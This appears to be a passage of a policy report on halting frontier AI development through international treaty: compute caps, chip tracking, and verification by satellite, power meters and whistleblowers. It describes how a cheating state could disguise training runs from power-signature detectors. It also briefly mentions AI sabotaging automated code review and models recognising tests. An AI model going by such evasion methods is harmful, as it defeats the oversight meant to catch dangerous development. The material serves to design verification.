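2. The warning could be shorter than that.
3. The means therefore have to exist before the warning comes.
4. States can build them in advance and keep them on standby.

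Standby has to include a way to decide quickly as well as the means to act. Waiting for a warning works only if the times needed to agree, build the means and put them into effect add up to no more than the length of the warning. If agreement takes five years, construction three years and use five weeks, and the warning lasts two years, the response would come about six years too late. Building the means and agreeing when to use them in advance would cut the response time to five weeks, but with the means alone it would still be more than five years. Bostrom and colleagues likewise want it to be possible to impose global arrangements much faster than states usually negotiate, ratify and implement treaties.

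#### Do agreements take years?

Someone has to explain why a treaty is needed, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up institutions, and by the time one reluctant country is ready, another may have changed its mind. Bostrom's main evidence is the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real threat, but they did not get rid of most of their weapons, even though doing so would have reduced the threat and saved more than ten trillion dollars. He finds the record on climate change no more encouraging, but he acknowledges the success of the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

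Three cases are too few to show how long an AI agreement would take, and the nuclear one may be a poor guide. Agreement should come more easily than nuclear disarmament has if the rivals are in a trust dilemma, but the Cold War is the better comparison if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. A shock could also speed up agreement. Bostrom expects that if easily made nuclear weapons had destroyed a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A dominant power might impose measures faster still. In either case the decision would take less time, but inspectors would still need training and monitoring systems would need testing.

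#### Would the warning be short?

In Bostrom's most vivid case, a laboratory publishes a biology result and a blogger works out how anybody could use it for mass destruction. The world then has days or even hours to respond. Frontier AI gives more notice, because building it takes many thousands of chips and people have warned about it publicly for years.

Useful warning time, though, starts only when those who have to act believe the warning. Bostrom points out that it could already be too late by then if a danger is easy to deny, or if explaining it would spread it. Researchers who look at the same AI systems still disagree about how fast the systems are improving, so governments may not be convinced until late. An intelligence explosion would leave them even less time. The claim that warning could be short is therefore sound for AI, although nobody can say how likely a short warning is.

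Better forecasting might give us more time to prepare. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues for it in a comment on Bostrom's paper (Ćirković, *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*). He objects that Bostrom treats invention as largely random, as if we could only wait for a black ball and then police its use. He argues that technologies develop step by step from existing ones, so researchers could map them in advance, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and mark the dangerous branches. He concedes that the task may look impossibly complex, but puts the burden of proof on those who say it cannot be done.

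A partial map would be useful, and tests of AI capabilities already provide pieces of one. But a map can also attract people to the dangers it marks. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen observes that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several power-oriented people to found what became the leading AI companies.

#### Does the capacity have to exist beforehand?

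Something like the Panopticon would clearly have to be prepared early, since no government could build a reliable one in days. The case for early preparation is weaker for AI that still depends on scarce chips and large data centres. Tracking those might take far less time than putting a camera on every person, in which case reaching agreement would be the slow part.

Preparation can also begin with partial measures. Bostrom suggests starting in the fields where black balls seem most likely. His examples for biotechnology include tracking key equipment, checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff and protecting whistleblowers. Such measures are useful even if nothing more ambitious follows, though he warns that they cover only some scenarios and may not last.

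#### Can states keep it on standby?

A government could build the means of surveillance and interception and at first use them very little, but someone might later misuse them. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that officials switch on only with a warrant. Those officials might obey the law for years, but their successors would inherit the cameras. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism". One safeguard would be a system that runs only with permission from several independent parties and shows each official only what he legitimately needs. Bostrom also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny, if the alternative is a hasty one begun in a crisis.

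Nielsen goes further and proposes "provably beneficial surveillance", which would come with very strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic dangers and protect people's liberties. This is a research aim and has no design yet. He thinks it may be a better aim than provably safe AI, which would not help if malicious people built their own AI. He notes that most surveillance systems have developed with little outside oversight, and he is encouraged by how little effort has gone into making surveillance provably beneficial.

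Even with honest operators, a standby system would have two practical limits. First, only the power to intervene could be kept idle. Monitoring would have to run continuously, because a record of who has which chips is useful only if it is current when someone needs it. Second, a system that nobody has run may not work. Bostrom notes that design flaws sometimes appear only after a period of normal operation. Regular exercises would help, but they would also make the system less idle.

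### Replies to the hypothesis

The economist Robin Hanson (Hanson (2018), *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*) doubts that the world is drifting towards easy nukes. He had seen no data series for guns, germs, hacking or anything else that supported claims by people in the technology industry that individuals and small groups could do ever more damage. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do. Sandberg's index of weapon lethality rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

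This is a fair challenge to claims about individuals, but it does not address the danger from rival states, which includes a race to build expensive AI. It is also not strong evidence against a sudden discovery. In the imagined 1930s of the Szilard example, a chart of weapons up to the day before the discovery would have shown nothing unusual. But this defence creates a problem for Bostrom, because it leaves little that could ever count against his hypothesis.

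Nielsen agrees that nobody can test the Vulnerable World Hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies and the danger of each depends on what else exists. Fire does less harm where there are fire engines and fire-resistant materials. He also describes a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. He sees a continuum between the two and thinks where people fall on it depends heavily on their training. Physicists, for example, have more experience than economists with simple rules that produce violent and unexpected results. Nielsen takes vulnerability seriously, but thinks remedies as extreme as Bostrom's are best considered when the hypothesis is very likely true and a catastrophic technology is imminent.

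Waiting until the danger is imminent would be too late for anything that takes years to build. But governments can decide about AI without settling the general hypothesis. They need to judge only one technology, which companies are already building and researchers can study as it develops. The remedy can therefore be an ability to find and stop a few large AI projects, which is far narrower than making everyone wear a camera.

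Hanson also worries that unlikely but extreme scenarios make bad policy, just as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law", and this objection is harder to answer. There are extreme scenarios on both sides, including some in which strong governance causes the disaster. Bostrom deliberately leaves aside most of the drawbacks of governance because they are well known. Hanson replies that anyone who looks for new benefits of governance should look for new harms too. Bostrom cannot rebut this from within his paper, which offers a reason for more governance but doesn't judge whether more governance would be better on balance. A standing power that its holders rarely use does less everyday harm, but any such judgement still has to include the chance of a lasting world tyranny.

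Ćirković adds that surveillance may create some of the people it is meant to catch. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. Tighter control would radicalise more people, which would seem to justify still tighter control. A novel is weak evidence, and Bostrom's reasoning suggests that moderate changes in the number of such people matter less than one might expect. Nobody knows how many willing destroyers a future technology would require, so he treats each power of ten as equally likely. If the range starts at one person, 8,000 willing people would cover about 3.9 powers of ten and 4,000 would cover 3.6. Halving their number would therefore cut the risk by about 8%, in line with his estimate of 5 to 10%, and doubling it would add about 8%. Radicalisation would have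 to multiply the apocalyptic residual many times over to change the risk substantially.

Supporters of a more sweeping reply defend what they call Enlightenment values, political liberty and technological progress. They argue that most dangerous inventions have an antidote, much as germs have vaccines, and that the safest course is to find the antidotes quickly. Suppose a dangerous technology would arrive in year 10 and its antidote in year 20. If all research went twice as fast, they would arrive in years 5 and 10, and the world would be exposed for five years instead of ten.

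The calculation is correct, but it helps only if an antidote exists and civilisation survives until it arrives. Bostrom thinks there may never be one for nuclear weapons, and an uncontrollable superintelligence might leave no time to develop one. The calculation also assumes that every kind of progress speeds up together, but if the antidote is a law or a treaty, it would not keep pace.

Defenders of Enlightenment values also distrust the remedy, a world government strong enough to police every dangerous technology. Such a government would want to stay in power, and might build AI and nuclear weapons to do so while suppressing whatever threatened its position. It might also lack the will to solve problems it had the power to solve. Many governments subsidise fossil fuels when they could tax pollution within their own borders. Bostrom calls the solution to safe first strike "trivial" once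 effective global governance exists, but most of the difficulty is in making that governance effective. These are strong objections to a government that watches everyone. A body that could only inspect and stop large AI projects would have fewer means of entrenching itself, but someone would still have to make sure that it acted when it should.

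## What a halt would have to control

To halt the development of more capable AI, states would have to deny developers something they need. Developers need compute, algorithms (the methods by which a model learns), training data, and people with the skill to combine them. Trained weights are also an input, because a developer can improve an existing model instead of starting from nothing. An input is easiest to control if few people have it, outsiders can see it, and states can take it back after it has spread.

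### Why most proposals start with chips

Chips come closest to meeting all three conditions. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them. TSMC relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and two or three companies dominate the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, conclude that governments could monitor this supply chain fairly easily and that a rival would struggle to copy it in secret. The supply chain may not stay this concentrated, since Meituan has already trained a model entirely on Chinese chips.

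Large sites are also hard to hide. Plans of this kind measure computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip that draws about 700 watts. A site with 100,000 of them uses 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and the transmission lines that supply it are visible by satellite. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be difficult to find. Governments can seize chips or switch them off, and most chips go out of use within a few years.

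Algorithms are much harder to control, because anyone can copy an idea and it can't be withdrawn once it spreads. Early research also needs little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them, and those larger tests are easier to detect.

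Data is hard to control. Developers train on text from the internet and on data that they generate artificially, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). States can contain trained weights only until someone publishes or steals them.

Fairly few people have the skills to develop frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that the group critical to frontier development probably numbers in the hundreds. States cannot erase what these people know, but they can pay them to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet nuclear scientists. Controlling people will matter less as AI takes over more of the research, because a program is far easier to copy and harder to find than a person.

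### The November 2025 draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a complete draft treaty for the United States and China to lead and other countries to join. Its members would promise not to build superintelligence and to prevent anyone on their territory from building it. Since nobody knows which step would produce it, members would also give up work that brings it materially closer.

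The limits on training depend on how much compute a developer uses:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval, accepts monitoring and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- For models that existed before the agreement, further training is illegal above 10^23 FLOP.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP on training compute is far below what frontier models use. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than ten times that amount, and by 2025 there were about 30 such models, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training, so they propose limiting compute instead. Officials could exempt projects they considered safe, such as medical software or self-driving cars, even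 above the cap.

The chip rules are meant to make these limits enforceable. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individuals have that many, but MIRI compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues chose the number partly because a cluster that small would take about two years to reach the cap.

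| Cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Planned registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | about 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | about 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | within 2 years |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | never |

The draft is inconsistent about how long members have to find and declare clusters. The treaty text gives them 120 days for every cluster above the limit, but in the appendix, clusters of 16 to 100 H100s are expected to take up to two years. A cluster of 90 H100s could reach the cap in about four months, long before the two years are up.

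Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could limit total production so that no country stockpiled chips for a breakout (a secret or open return to forbidden development).

The non-proliferation terms are aimed mainly at countries outside the agreement. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but sales of the machines that make chips would need special approval, because a country might build chip factories and then leave the agreement. Members would normally sell neither to outsiders, and would need authorisation to sell them even ordinary processors made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, a category much broader than AI chips. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips over the internet, and Scher and colleagues hope that the right to own chips would persuade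 countries to join. Sanctions and, as a last resort, force would back up these terms.

Scher and colleagues do not expect states to accept all this at once. In the hypothetical path they sketch, the United States and China first issue a joint declaration, and each starts tracking its own chips. The two governments then set up secure channels and tell each other about large training runs in advance. Next, they negotiate limits and try out inspections before the full agreement takes effect. The members would use the halt to work on making superintelligence safe, and would eventually allow its development.

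*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same limit of 10^24 FLOP two years before Scher and colleagues, with regulation starting at 10^21. The treaty would also have banned possessing or using any model above the limit. By mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 such models, many with published weights, and Scher and colleagues would restrict new training but leave existing models in use. Miotti expected better algorithms to reduce the compute needed for dangerous AI, so he planned for states to review the limits at least once a year and lower them. Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research on such algorithms.

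### How better algorithms erode a cap

A cap on compute holds back capabilities only while developers cannot get more out of the same compute. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year, so a given result takes a third as much compute each year. After three years, a developer who obeyed a cap of 10^24 FLOP could train a model that would originally have taken 27 times as much (3 × 3 × 3), or 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the factor would be 216, and the same cap would allow a model that would originally have taken about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

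States could keep capabilities level by lowering the cap on training and the limit on unmonitored clusters by the same factor.

| After three years | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Algorithms improve 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| What 10^24 FLOP is worth in original terms | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| Cap that keeps capabilities level | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| Equivalent of the 16-H100 limit | 0.6 of an H100 | 0.07 of an H100 |

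MIRI puts one H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. At threefold progress, the limit would fall to the computing power of roughly two to six home computers within three years. At sixfold progress, it would fall to less than one home computer, and the cap on training would be below the level at which the draft now lets people train without permission.

The true rate is very uncertain. Scher and colleagues use threefold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of about twofold to sixfold. Both figures come from 2024 research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that reached the same ability with different amounts of compute, and finds a median improvement of about tenfold a year. It has few data points, and the individual reductions range from twofold to 400-fold.

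*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect algorithmic progress to erode a compute cap more slowly at small scales. An earlier estimate put the efficiency gain over a decade at 22,000-fold, but for models trained with only 10^16 FLOP it may have been about 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year. A cap that limited everyone to models that small might therefore last well. The caps under discussion are about a hundred million times higher, so this result is weak evidence of how fast they would erode.

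Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Another such discovery could undermine a compute cap before anyone could lower it.

All these rates come from a period when developers had more compute for experiments every year. A halt would leave researchers with less compute and money, so the worked example may overstate the erosion. If AI did most of the research, the example could understate it.

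A growing supply of chips can weaken a halt even if algorithms do not improve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which compute keeps growing, so that a secret project needs less and less time to reach the frontier at which development paused. In one illustrative case, two countries can sustain cooperation for just under 19 months. Limits on chip production, which the draft treats as optional, could therefore be essential to a long halt.

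### What lower caps and research limits would cost

Lower caps would mainly restrict lawful uses. They would first affect university laboratories and small companies, and eventually people who own a powerful home computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. This is their main reason for restricting research, though they accept that doing so is normally a bad idea.

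The proposed restrictions cover training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and methods for spreading training across many small sites. They also cover better AI chips and better ways of making them. States would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited work as well as from doing it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would still be allowed unless it advanced AI's general abilities.

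That exception may be hard to apply. A chemist who finds a more efficient way to train a model of molecules might also have found a more efficient way to train a language model. Officials would have to decide whether the exception covered such work, and could redraw the boundary as the technology changed. Useful work with no connection to superintelligence could also be held back. More efficient chips, for example, would save electricity but also make a secret data centre easier to hide.

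Governments have restricted science before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even in a private laboratory. The courts have not settled whether this violates the American right to free speech, because the government dropped a 1979 case that might have reached the Supreme Court. Biologists accepted limits voluntarily in 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California led to guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments with DNA. These precedents suggest that research limits are possible, but many people in private companies already know how to build AI.

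Scher guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, and calls the figure speculative. The remaining researchers could still do a lot in secret. Eight H100s is half the number that the draft leaves unmonitored, so if half of recent innovations needed fewer than eight, researchers could have developed them on unmonitored chips.

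### What already escapes control

Published weights are the clearest gap. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from using models they have already downloaded, so they try to prevent only large improvements to those models. But a small group with 16 unmonitored H100s could reach the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training in about 73 days, and then exceed it. This gap matters more as developers shift their compute towards post-training.

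A halt that began after someone had published a dangerous model would have to control everyone who could run it. Barnett and Scher expect developers to openly release highly capable models if governments continue to intervene little. The draft assumes that states act before such a release. In August 2025, its authors thought it was not obvious that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. That judgement looks doubtful after an investigation at Anthropic in which METR attributed most of the recent acceleration there to AI doing research on AI. States might now have to restrict what existing models do as well as the training of new ones, and Scher and colleagues regard this as harder and more intrusive.

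Many existing chips are also missing from official records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. Even a small fraction of these could form a cluster well above the limit. Scher and colleagues argue against tracking only new production, even if new chips soon vastly outnumber old ones, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. This is right as long as the old chips still work and are numerous enough to train something dangerous.

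### Is the draft unworkable or too broad?

The most obvious objection is that states have no intention of signing such an agreement. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not exist. MIRI replies that policies often lack support until they suddenly gain it, and that a near miss or a surge of public concern could change governments' minds. That possibility is a reason to have a draft ready, but it does not make agreement likely.

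Scher and colleagues want an agreement that can last for decades, which governments could end sooner if they found a solution. Some may object that decades is too long, especially if AI could soon do the research needed to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems capable of such research might be untrustworthy, and that nobody knows how long the problem will take. This is a sensible way to plan under uncertainty, but someone who puts the chance of extinction far below the 10% that Scher and colleagues use to make their case could reasonably reject a halt because of the medicines, products and knowledge that would be lost.

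Scher and colleagues admit that some of their wording needs work, including their definition of AI, which may be too broad. They want to make clear that it excludes spellcheckers and simple image recognition. A more basic weakness, they concede, is that other approaches to AI might need far less compute than today's neural networks. Chip controls would do little to stop these approaches, and a few researchers with ordinary computers might be able to pursue them unnoticed.

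The draft is also arguably too lenient. If states destroyed existing chips and closed the chip factories, a country that wanted to build superintelligence might need a decade or more to replace them. Under the draft, that country would still have its data centres and could start at once. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can keep using the AI they already have, and they rely on inspectors to notice a breakout early enough for other states to stop it.

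## Detecting a breach while it can still be answered

States will keep to a halt only if they expect verification (checking that the parties keep the agreement) to catch a rival's breach early enough for them to respond. When a party returns to forbidden development (a breakout), the response window is the time the others have to act before the breach becomes decisive. Finding a breach after ten months leaves two months to act if the window is twelve months long, but is too late if the window is eight.

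*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared chips are doing what their owners claim, and they have to rule out undeclared work at known or hidden data centres.

### Looking for hidden data centres

Satellites are the least intrusive method, because a state can use them without anyone's permission. The main visible sign of a data centre is its cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how this sign becomes less distinctive as sites get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket,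 and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

The 10-megawatt detection limit rests on a single open-source study, whose software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. But these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Under the November 2025 draft treaty, even 1,000 H100s could reach the training cap in about 12 days.

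Getting electricity records requires the power company's cooperation, and the records only partly narrow the search. Data centres draw steady power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. A hidden site drawing 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 H100s, would be one of millions of ordinary commercial customers.

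Inspectors can also count chips and look for the missing ones. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it located the sites of only 15% because it looked only at large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If 1% of those were in one building, it would hold 10,000 chips, about the smallest site that satellites reliably find. New chips are easier to follow because few factories make them. If inspectors track all later production, the hidden stock cannot grow, so a good count at the start of an agreement matters a great deal.

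### Checking what known chips are doing

Once a government has declared a site, inspectors can visit it, count the chips, install tamper-proof cameras and confirm that idle machines stay off. States could do most of this today. But counting the chips doesn't show what they are used for, since the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions with a permitted one.

A power meter on the cable into a data centre can help reveal whether the site is training AI. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Serving customers doesn't produce this rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) describe software they wrote to track the rhythm even as it drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised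 training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate.

They then tried eight ways of hiding training runs. The only one that worked was to vary the amount of work in each cycle wildly. In its strongest form, this hid up to 73% of five-minute samples, but the software still caught at least 87% of the runs over a whole day. In small experiments, the disguise also meant that a cheat needed 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute to get the same result. That is a heavy burden, but a determined state could bear it, since seven to fourteen months of algorithmic progress would make up for it if algorithms become three times as efficient each year.

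These results come from simulated data centres, and other work with a similar rhythm also sets off the alarm. The false-alarm rate for a day of observation was 0.1%, so inspectors watching a thousand honest sites would get about one false alarm a day. They would need a way to follow up each alarm without accusing anyone.

To learn which model a site is training, inspectors need more access. Baker and colleagues describe three technical approaches:

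- Security features built into the chips could keep a log of their activity. These would give the clearest view, but the inspecting state has to trust whoever made the chips.
- Network taps could intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work. Engineers could fit some versions to existing chips, while the strongest would need redesigned hardware.
- Inspectors could rerun part of the declared work on a separate computer that both sides trust. They would also check that the declared work adds up to the total that the site's power use implies, much as an auditor checks receipts against a bank balance.

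None of the three is ready to withstand a state that is trying to cheat. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones treaties most need are the least mature. Cloud companies already keep usage records, and software has recognised training with 95% accuracy where customers cooperate. Chips that securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. The H100 already has operation counters, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them.

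Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reach a similar view of the technology but think states could probably verify many agreements even at very short notice, given enough political will. These positions are compatible if states accept crude methods at first. Koopmanschap and Barten would have inspectors switch off any group of chips whose activity they cannot identify, and check that it stays off. While the technology is immature, the shutdown would therefore be broader and more harmless work would be lost.

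### What people know

A large secret project needs staff, any of whom might reveal it. Interviews and whistleblower programmes can expose hidden sites and false declarations, and they require no new technology. Baker and colleagues point out that how well these methods work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

Governments can improve the odds of detecting a breach by rewarding whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar reward for exposing secret AI projects, along with asylum for the whistleblower's family, which would matter most in countries where speaking out is dangerous. Lie detectors are less promising. The CIA requires its staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have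 not established that these are a reliable way to screen people.

### Verifying limits on research

Rules against research are the hardest to verify because much of it needs only a few chips. The 28 methods that Scher catalogued in June 2026 for verifying such rules fall into four groups.

| Target | Number | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants, sting operations | Research needs few chips and has little physical footprint |
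| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, monitoring of work devices | Proving that the review covers everything |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods, screening of what people ask AI models to do | No effect on undeclared chips |
| Spread of models and knowledge | 3 | Better protection of weights, algorithms and data | Well-equipped states can steal them |

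Five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. An order from a country's leaders to report secret projects, for example, makes cheating less likely but does not reveal it.

Scher informally ranks the methods within each group, weighing effectiveness against drawbacks such as lost privacy. He does not score intrusiveness separately, but it varies widely. He considers whistleblower channels minimally invasive, while the most intrusive methods might require researchers to work in secured rooms without their phones, on computers that inspectors monitor. Resident auditors would have a precedent, since US regulators have stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Automated code review could expose fewer company secrets than a human auditor would, if the software reported only suspected breaches. Inspectors would then have to make sure that nobody could fool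 the software and that the AI doing the review was not sabotaging it.

He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best means of finding secret projects, and automated review to work best at declared companies. He thinks signed statements from employees are easy to obtain but would not stop a competent cheat. Testing models for unexplained improvements could only prompt further investigation, partly because models are getting better at recognising tests.

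One of his more promising ideas is to check every training run on large registered clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory might discover a new method on a few hidden chips, but it would need a large cluster to make full use of it, and inspectors could catch it there. This would not help against a state with its own large hidden cluster.

Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult problem, and is unsure how easily states could verify limits on research. AI is likely to make secret projects harder to detect, because a project that no longer needs human experts has fewer people who might reveal it.

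### How much openness a state can afford

More intrusive methods reveal more about cheating, but also more about a state's other activities. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to make a state's weapons visible enough to prove that the state is complying, but not so visible that its security suffers. If no form of monitoring does both, rivals go on arming even though an agreement would benefit them all.

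This problem is acute for AI because an inspector who can read training code might copy it, and a complete register of data centres would also identify targets for sabotage or bombing. Drawing on Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Katzke and Futerman argue that inspectors learn more secrets by accident when a technology is closely integrated with a country's other activities. They therefore expect arms control for AI in general to fail. They are more hopeful about a ban on developing superintelligence, because states in a trust dilemma can accept weaker proof of compliance and so reveal less. This argument does not apply if the states are in a prisoner's dilemma.

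One remedy is to measure only what the agreement covers. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They used a device that detected neutrons from the warheads, with little disruption to the missile bases. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites this case and argues that AI has no comparable test for harmful outcomes. A power meter could show that a site is training a model without revealing the weights or the data, but not whether the model is dangerous.

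States can also limit what inspectors learn. Baker and colleagues propose doing the analysis on small, jointly guarded computers that would report whether a rule had been broken and keep the underlying data secret. They also propose confining inspections to projects that use thousands of chips. That threshold protects ordinary users, but it leaves out the small experiments that a ban on research would have to cover.

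*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes encouraging precedents. With a wide range of precautions, states have accepted cameras and inspectors close to secret centrifuge designs, and Washington and Moscow have let each other's inspectors near sensitive missiles and warheads. Baker thinks that with similar preparation, the secrecy problems of AI would be no worse than the ones nuclear negotiators managed. But the precautions for AI may have to be stricter, because model weights are easier to steal than a warhead and fit on a hard drive.

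### How the response window shrinks

Even a reliable detection system could become too slow as a pause goes on. Gan shows why with a model of two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader's methods, and copying at first accounts for 81% of its progress. If the leader halts, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, so it takes 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

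If both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but their compute doubles every six months, so the later the follower starts cheating, the less time it needs to reach the frozen frontier. This catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months by month 24. Gan takes the leader's response window to be the catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart its own programme.

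A rule that inspectors must find any breach within a year would therefore go out of date. If the follower began cheating in month 12 and inspectors found out ten months later, they would have met the deadline, but the follower would have overtaken the leader 8.61 months after it began cheating.

#### When an agreement can hold

Each country in the example gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a country that discovers a breach in time will start racing again, because 1.0 is better than 0.6, and the country that cheated then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

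The first condition is deterrence, which means that cheating must not pay on average. Let w be the response window in months and m the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect an ongoing breach. The chance that they miss it throughout the window is e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if 2.5 is at least 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)), which simplifies to:

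m ≥ 0.383/w

A shorter window therefore calls for more monitoring. The second condition is participation, which means that the agreement must be worth its cost to both countries. Cooperation gains each of them 1.5 compared with a race, and monitoring costs each of them 27m, so they will join only if:

m ≤ 1.5/27 ≈ 0.0556

Both conditions can hold only while the window is at least 6.89 months (0.383/0.0556). The follower's catch-up time falls to that length in month 18.9.

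| Month of the pause | Response window, in months | Monitoring needed to deter | Most that either country will pay for | Can cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.0556 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 0.0556 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 0.0556 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.0556 | No |

At the minimum level of monitoring needed for deterrence, inspectors have only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, just enough to make cheating not worth the risk. A government that feared for its survival would probably want better odds. To cut the chance of a successful breakout to 10% at the start of the pause, m would have to be about 0.19, more than three times what either country is willing to pay for.

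#### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

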